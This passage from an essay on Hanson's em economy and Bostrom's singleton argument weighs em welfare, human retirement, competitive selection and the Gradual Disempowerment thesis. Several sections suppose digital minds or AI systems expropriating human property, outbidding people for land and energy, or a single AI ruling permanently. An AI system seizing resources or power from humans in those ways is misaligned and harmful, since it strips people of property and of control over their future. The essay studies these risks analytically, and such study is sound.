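Chapter 11 also considers whether digital workers would effectively be slaves. Bostrom suggests that investors could copy people who willingly work for subsistence pay, and perhaps select workers who would give any surplus back to their owners. These workers could have full legal rights and still be as profitable as slaves. One commenter on the reading-group guide called selecting for such generosity fanciful, since workers at subsistence have almost nothing to donate. Another replied that ems would agree to almost any experiment on their minds to avoid starvation.

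Hanson objected in the same discussion that a low wage is "just not like being a slave". Most people in history were poor, and most of them were not slaves. The distinction is real, but the freedom to quit protects an em less than it protects a farmer. An em without savings that quits must find another employer before its hardware rent is due, so its right to quit is only as valuable as its other offers, which would all pay about the same. Employers might still compete on how they treat their workers, if better treatment costs little.

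#### Pain and threats

Hanson doubts that pain motivates skilled workers, partly because employers rarely use it today. Caplan replies that today's workers are free to leave. His reply is sound, since the behaviour of modern employers is weak evidence of how slave owners would behave.

Caplan's objection does not show that em owners would choose terror. A slave and a free em cost the same to run, so when free workers earn only subsistence, owning a slave saves almost nothing. According to Alexander, this is one of Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery, along with strong rule of law. Cruelty would be profitable only if it raised output above what a willing worker produces, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to torture the robot-like workaholics Caplan himself expects. His objection is stronger for jobs that no suitable volunteer will do at the going wage, or if the first owners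 acquire minds they did not choose.

Hanson acknowledges another route to torture, in which a criminal steals a copy of an em's mind. He expects most ems to work hard to prevent this "mind theft". The thief could run the stolen mind in secret and copy it as cheaply as any employer could. If being tortured counts as −2,000 on the scale used above, one tortured em in 400 would cancel out the welfare of the other 399. Unless police could keep such crimes rare, good average working conditions would not be enough to make the em world good on the total view.

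#### Copies that end after a few hours

Hanson expects that at any given time most ems would be "spurs", copies made for a task lasting a few hours, which then end or retire to a much slower speed. He thinks ems would see the choice to end a spur as "Do I want to remember this?" rather than as a question of death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* answers "Really?" to his claim that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a rather small loss.

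If what matters is that someone with the same memories and projects carries on, Hanson is right that little is lost when a spur ends, because the original em lacks only the spur's few hours. Someone who thinks each spur is a separate person will see billions of early deaths. On the total view, it makes no difference in itself whether one em runs for a year or a succession of spurs uses the same hardware for that year, provided the hours feel equally good. People who share Hanson's idea of identity will probably see this as a merit of the total view, while those who don't will see it as a serious defect.

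The longer-lived ems would eventually become too inflexible to keep their jobs, but retirement could be cheap because an em can slow down. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which a one per cent return on its savings would cover indefinitely. It would experience about one week every twenty years, and would depend on its data centre surviving throughout.

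### Disowning our descendants

Even if em lives are good by the ems' own standards, a reader might dislike a civilisation of specialists who hardly do anything but work. In *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson compares this reader to a parent considering disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He argues that the parent should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is a core value or just an opinion adopted in support of something deeper, and would be wise to study the child's life in some detail. Foragers have often despised nearby farmers, and farmers have despised industrial society. Hanson thinks we would have advised both to look more closely before disowning anyone.

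He asks readers to do the same for ems: to find out what they enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of our own era. But he does not ask readers to approve of them. He says people who fight to prevent the em era may be acting on their true core values. To those who still want to disown their descendants after studying them, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." *The Age of Em* closes with nearly the same advice. Hanson later took a firmer position on AI. His 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, was published under a subheading that says we "must free our artificial descendants" to choose what they will become.

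The comparison with parents helps expose hasty disgust, but it helps less in deciding whether the em era should happen, because a parent who disowns a child rejects someone who already exists. People who consider preventing the em era are more like a couple deciding whether to have a child, and they can decline without wronging anybody. The ems' approval is also partly a product of selection, since an economy that copies only people who accept its terms will be full of such people whatever the terms are.

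Alexander concedes that it is hard to object, on utilitarian grounds, to people whom employers selected for being happy to work eighteen hours a day. He replies that *Brave New World* also offers plenty of food, low crime and full employment. He is impatient with people who approve of all future values in advance, because he thinks they imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. Our values may be "provincial and arbitrary", he writes, but they are ours, and we may make great sacrifices to defend them.

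Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the em era would preserve more of those values than Alexander thinks. He argues that most of the people we admire are workaholics. Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still finds time to write long, careful essays, so an em economy would have demand for many copies of him, much as he is. Hanson can't believe that most people would see no value in ems who are similarly productive and absorbed in their work, but he grants that it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

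This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a life of work must be empty. It doesn't fully answer Alexander, who writes essays because he wants to, after finishing the work that pays him. People admire devoted scientists and novelists partly for what they chose to pursue. An em might be equally absorbed in drafting contracts because employers copied the one lawyer who never tires of it. Whether that is a loss depends on how much choosing one's work matters apart from enjoying it, and studying the ems would not decide that question.

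### What would happen to biological humans

Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but they would own everything from which the em economy grew. Hanson expects them to live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. Savings that kept pace with the em economy would double every month. Caplan has long accepted this part of the forecast. He wrote on Econlib that he and Hanson had almost completely agreed in conversation that humans could stay well above subsistence while intelligent machines earned only enough to subsist.

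Bostrom is less optimistic. He describes a possible future in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by anti-ageing medicine and other marvels that they can't afford. The guide to his chapter calls this unlikely as long as humans own some capital, keep others from taking it and avoid a large rise in the human population. That leaves out people who own nothing when wages collapse, who would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

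All of this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson argues that people today don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order that everyone relies on. Ems might hold back for the same reason, especially because retired ems would be as slow and vulnerable as humans. Caplan replies that ems would experience millennia in one human year. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent.

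Caplan does not state how many generations he assumes, but it must be about 100 a year. The chance that humans keep their property through one generation is 0.995, and through 100 generations it is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. That leaves a 39 per cent chance of losing it. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, 100 generations a year means that each lasts only ten subjective years. The risk falls considerably if generations are longer:

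| Subjective length of a generation | Generations per human year | Chance of expropriation in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The last row may fit Hanson's scenario best, since he expects careers to last about a century. Caplan also chose the 0.5 per cent as an illustration, and the risk need not stay constant. It might be highest in the first months, when humans own most of the wealth and em institutions are new. Caplan's general point still holds. For a human to enjoy two years of secure retirement, property law would have to last some 2,000 years of em experience, through changes nobody can foresee. Caplan does not expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would select ems for docility.

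Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whose welfare matters. Caplan takes his "descendants" to be biological humans, so he finds a future in which they own everything comforting, however the ems live. Hanson counts the ems as descendants too. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, he told a critic that the critic's horror makes sense only to people who think consciousness and moral value require one particular kind of atom.

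If ems count equally, the total view gives them a reason to take human property. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. They cite Parfit's observation that a very large population can have the same effect even if no member is unusually happy. Suppose the income of one retired human at welfare 80 could support a thousand more ems at welfare 5. Transferring that income would replace 80 units of welfare with 5,000. A defender of the total view could still oppose confiscation on Hanson's grounds, that it would damage a legal order the ems also need, but the humans' safety would then depend on how much their property rights were worth to the ems.

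## Whether competition should be controlled by a single authority

Hanson expects a shared legal order to protect retired humans from the ems. Bostrom doubts that anything short of a singleton could protect eudaemonic agents once competition starts to select against them. In his 2004 paper, he argues that if competition would by default eliminate these agents, by removing either consciousness or everything except work, humanity can prevent this only by taking control of its own evolution. He did not claim that competition would eliminate them.

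Bostrom also rejects the idea that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

### Preventing unwanted minds or changing what pays

Bostrom sees only two remedies. Society could prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or it could change the fitness function, the rule, set by nature and institutions, that determines which kinds of agent multiply.

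An em can prevent copying errors by checking that a copy is identical before running it, but new kinds of mind could also come from recombined modules, enhancement and ordinary learning. Preventing all of these would require a ban on experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and give up leisure, and he sees no ethical way to make them disappear. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

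The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Laws and customs already affect who reproduces, so Bostrom does not think that adjusting them amounts to propping up the weak. A ban on mental outsourcing would forbid it even where the gains are largest, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

As an invented example, suppose a whole mind can do either of two jobs for $100, while rented modules can do the first for $70 and the second for $20. A $40 tax on each job done by modules raises their prices to $110 and $60. Whole minds then keep the first job, and modules still do the second, where they save the most. The government can spend the revenue on subsidies.

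Bostrom wants the policy to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. The policy would not aim to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, because unconscious robots might own a growing share of the economy and still make eudaemonic agents richer.

### Why one country could not do it alone

If only one country taxed outsourcing, it would pay $100 for work that its neighbours get for $70. Like eudaemonic agents who spend part of their wealth on enjoyment, it would grow more slowly than its rivals and own a shrinking share of total wealth. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this decline might drop its policy long before any rival overran it.

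Selection would thus resume between countries, and only an authority without outside rivals could maintain the tax for long. Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton, a term that covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life unregulated, provided it could intervene when some development threatened its constitution.

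The conclusion holds only if rivals can turn greater wealth into control. A country that can defend its borders indefinitely may keep its way of life even if it becomes tiny relative to its rivals, although it would have no influence over the resources outside its borders.

### Whether markets or alliances could do the job

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt a possible free-market objection, that no subsidy is needed because people who value enjoyment will pay for it themselves.

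- Property may be insecure. Efficient agents could rob eudaemonic ones outright or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and nobody yet owns the resources of space.
- Values may drift. If one eudaemonic agent in a hundred turns into a pure worker in each generation and none turn back, fewer than 1 per cent remain after 500 generations.
- People may free-ride. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

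Free riding seems the least serious problem, since eudaemonic agents would spend resources on their own enjoyment even if nobody spent any on posterity's, and ems need not age. Drift is harder to dismiss. Bostrom suggests that an em could make a safety pact, letting a trusted copy of itself reverse any change to its mind that it would not have approved beforehand, but this would help only ems that wanted to stay as they were.

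Bostrom also considers what would happen if property rights broke down altogether. He expects that alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others, so war would not simply set one group against the other. Advanced agents might use mind-scanning to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance. Coalitions competing for members could then offer eudaemonic agents lasting security that the winners could not revoke, and some of these agents would survive. But a victorious alliance that enforces its laws on everyone is itself a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without a war.

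### The race for unclaimed space

Bostrom draws on Hanson's own work for the problem of unowned resources. Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of interstellar colonisation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which "seeds" land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. He also assumed that colonists differ in values and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which of them are at the front.

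If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it has N/A successful offspring. At the leading edge, this number settles at one. If it were higher, some colonists could launch sooner, with fewer seeds, and still have enough survivors to pull ahead. The colonists at the front are therefore those with the highest average speed, and they use the growth at each star to replace seeds that die on the way.

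Tough seeds also have an advantage at the frontier. Suppose a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving a trip, and the risk per unit of distance is constant. A seed that can travel twice as far at the same overall risk has one chance in a million of surviving the original trip, the square root of the plain seed's chance. Doubling its range again raises that to one in a thousand. A colony that used part of its resources for art or leisure would have less to put into seeds, and would fall behind.

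This is why Bostrom thinks secure property at home would not be enough. He proposes setting up the singleton before the race begins. The singleton could then give every colonist it sends out a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Bostrom suggests postponing wide colonisation until the technology for this is reliable.

However, selection needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops. Settlers who travel very long distances in one step would go through few generations, so competition among them might lead to different strategies. This does more to weaken the prediction about who reaches distant galaxies than the one about ems on Earth, who can copy themselves in moments.

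Hanson (2008) agrees with Bostrom that our descendants' behaviour in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, but the two disagree about whether the benefits of that coordination would outweigh its drawbacks.

### The risk of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He treats the question of which policies to promote now as separate from his argument.

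In "The Totalitarian Threat", which Assadi quotes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Caplan argues that a world dictatorship might last, partly because there would be no freer country to compare it with. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders could avoid all change, which is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten them.

Bostrom's singleton can maintain its subsidies because it has no outside competitors, so no constitution can keep that benefit and also remove the danger Caplan describes. A singleton could still have elections, courts and autonomous regions, but if these failed, no outside power would remain to correct it.

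### Hanson's case against control

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity, once safe from extinction, should hold a "long reflection", spending centuries to millions of years working out what is valuable before it reshapes the universe. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objected that the many small local choices of ordinary life add up within decades to practically irreversible changes. He argued that preventing these changes would take a far stronger and more intrusive government than preventing a nuclear war would. People would also grow used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Hanson has said he would prefer an unconstrained age of em to a reflection that never ends.

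This is a strong objection to freezing society, which Bostrom also opposes. It is a weaker objection to a tax on outsourcing, which would leave people free to change in most ways. Still, Hanson's point about small changes makes it harder to believe that a singleton could interfere only lightly, because if values can drift through millions of unremarkable choices, an authority that wants to preserve them has to monitor much of ordinary life.

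In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson went further and predicted that with enough evolution our descendants will know explicitly that what they value is having more descendants. He thought a world government would not change this, because if it made rules about who may reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at influencing it. The only way he saw to avoid this outcome was to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would require a strong civilisation-wide government, would work only until we met expanding aliens, and would risk a slow "rot". He did not think the benefit justified these drawbacks.

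Hanson's point about influence is a serious problem for Bostrom's subsidies. Officials can only pay agents for passing a test, not for being eudaemonic. Since nobody knows how to measure consciousness, selection would favour minds that pass the test using few resources and lobby to keep it easy. A singleton could revise its test, but it would have to keep doing so indefinitely because agents would profit from beating it.

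Hanson conceded in a note added the same day that many equilibria may be possible, including some in which the agents that reproduce most also promote other values. Such an equilibrium is very close to what Bostrom hopes to achieve by changing the fitness function, but Hanson doubted whether anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

Hanson later softened his prediction that highly evolved descendants would have alien values. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compared the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to set policy. Agents who need allies gain by professing values that show which group they belong to, so the values our descendants declare might be less alien than he had expected. This only partly addresses Bostrom's concern, because professing a love of music has little value if nobody enjoys the music.

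### Cultural drift and the values competition selects

Hanson's recent work seems at first to conflict with this acceptance of evolution. In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he said that in the 1700s hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures faced war and famine, and those with harmful habits tended to lose out. Now, he argued, there is almost a single world culture. Wealth protects it from its mistakes, and people celebrate those who change its norms, so it drifts without correction. Low fertility is his main example.

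*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* records Hanson saying in a 2024 talk that he was "scared", and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as feeling "betrayed and adrift". In October 2026, he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways other than "mass death and fragmentation" to drive adaptation.

This is largely consistent with Hanson's earlier view. A world monoculture resembles a loose singleton, and Hanson thinks it is decaying for the reason he gave in 2021, a lack of competition. He told The Generalist that morals can be adaptive but that there is no objective way to agree on the right ones. If he is right about cultural drift, Bostrom's singleton would need another way to expose its errors, because it would have no rivals to do so.

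Someone who accepted whatever competition selects would have no reason to fear high-fertility sects replacing a shrinking, low-fertility civilisation, since competition would have selected the sects. Hanson wants to avoid that outcome, so he must value something in the present civilisation that its successors might lack, or at least care how much suffering the replacement involves.

Hanson's proposed remedy, futarchy, is also a form of deliberate steering. In this system of government, which he invented, citizens decide democratically what they want, and prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, estimate which policies would achieve it. But the goals still come from the culture that Hanson believes is drifting. If citizens did not care about their society's long-run survival, futarchy could help them efficiently pursue goals that lead to its decline.

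Hanson can answer that he wants selection to continue by gentler means. In that case, he and Bostrom both want people to change how selection works. Bostrom would protect valued traits even when they are a competitive disadvantage, whereas Hanson would mainly keep culture adaptive and let its values change.

### How likely it is that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

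Any one of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. It might form voluntarily or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of world output, and a similar jump today could take one country from 15 per cent to 95.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central ruler. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day, policing the system themselves. Future states might jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce agreements, if each could trust that the other had not sabotaged the design.
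- A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its competitors. Remote islands once protected hunter-gatherers from farmers in this way, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

A permanent alliance would count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, so his argument already covers much of Assadi's second condition. The real alternative to a singleton is defensive advantage. Assadi cites Shulman's argument that groups could compete hard until they were safe and only then pursue what they value. This strategy would remove much of the disadvantage Bostrom expects eudaemonic agents to have, provided they still held the same values by then.

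The three conditions also give a way to estimate the risk. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Assadi's, that the chance of no world government is 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government is 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given the absence of both is 50 per cent. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

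If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, 18 per cent is a lower bound on its chance. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance is 10 per cent, the 18 per cent falls to about 16. Ruling out an evolutionary future takes a good deal of confidence, because three equal chances would each have to be under about 22 per cent for the product before this adjustment to fall below 1 per cent.

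None of this establishes how likely Bostrom's uninhabited society is. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future is good or bad, and the inhabitants of Hanson's em world could enjoy living in it. Assadi also warns that if competition determines history, deliberate attempts to stop it may achieve little.

Bostrom still holds in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that keeping average income high in the long run would require coordination to limit population. The book is mainly about what people would do with their lives once technology had solved their practical problems.

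### The same worry about AI that nobody emulated

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the worry about competition to AI systems that are not copies of people. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI takes over the work, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and money no longer goes mainly to people who will spend it on human needs.

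In a milder version of the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy. In a harsher one, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Neither version requires a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about the loss of human influence, which would occur even if the AI systems were conscious and happy. Hanson might therefore regard some versions of it as one generation replacing another.

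Their argument also suggests that a singleton meant to restrain competition could come under the control of those who win it. Companies that gain from replacing people would use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

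Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, and their expectations of advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as automatic. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in others. A protest movement would also have to succeed in every major power, because otherwise the countries that gave in to it would face the same disadvantage as Bostrom's lone taxing state.

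Some people building AI already expect a different kind of singleton. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thought permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not ideal but much better than everyone dying. Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, instead wants many AI systems to compete under well-defined incentives, much as modern institutions have partly curbed predation among humans. Someone would still have to set those incentives and enforce them against every system that could gain by ignoring them. A single country that did so would face the competitive pressure that led Bostrom to suggest a singleton.
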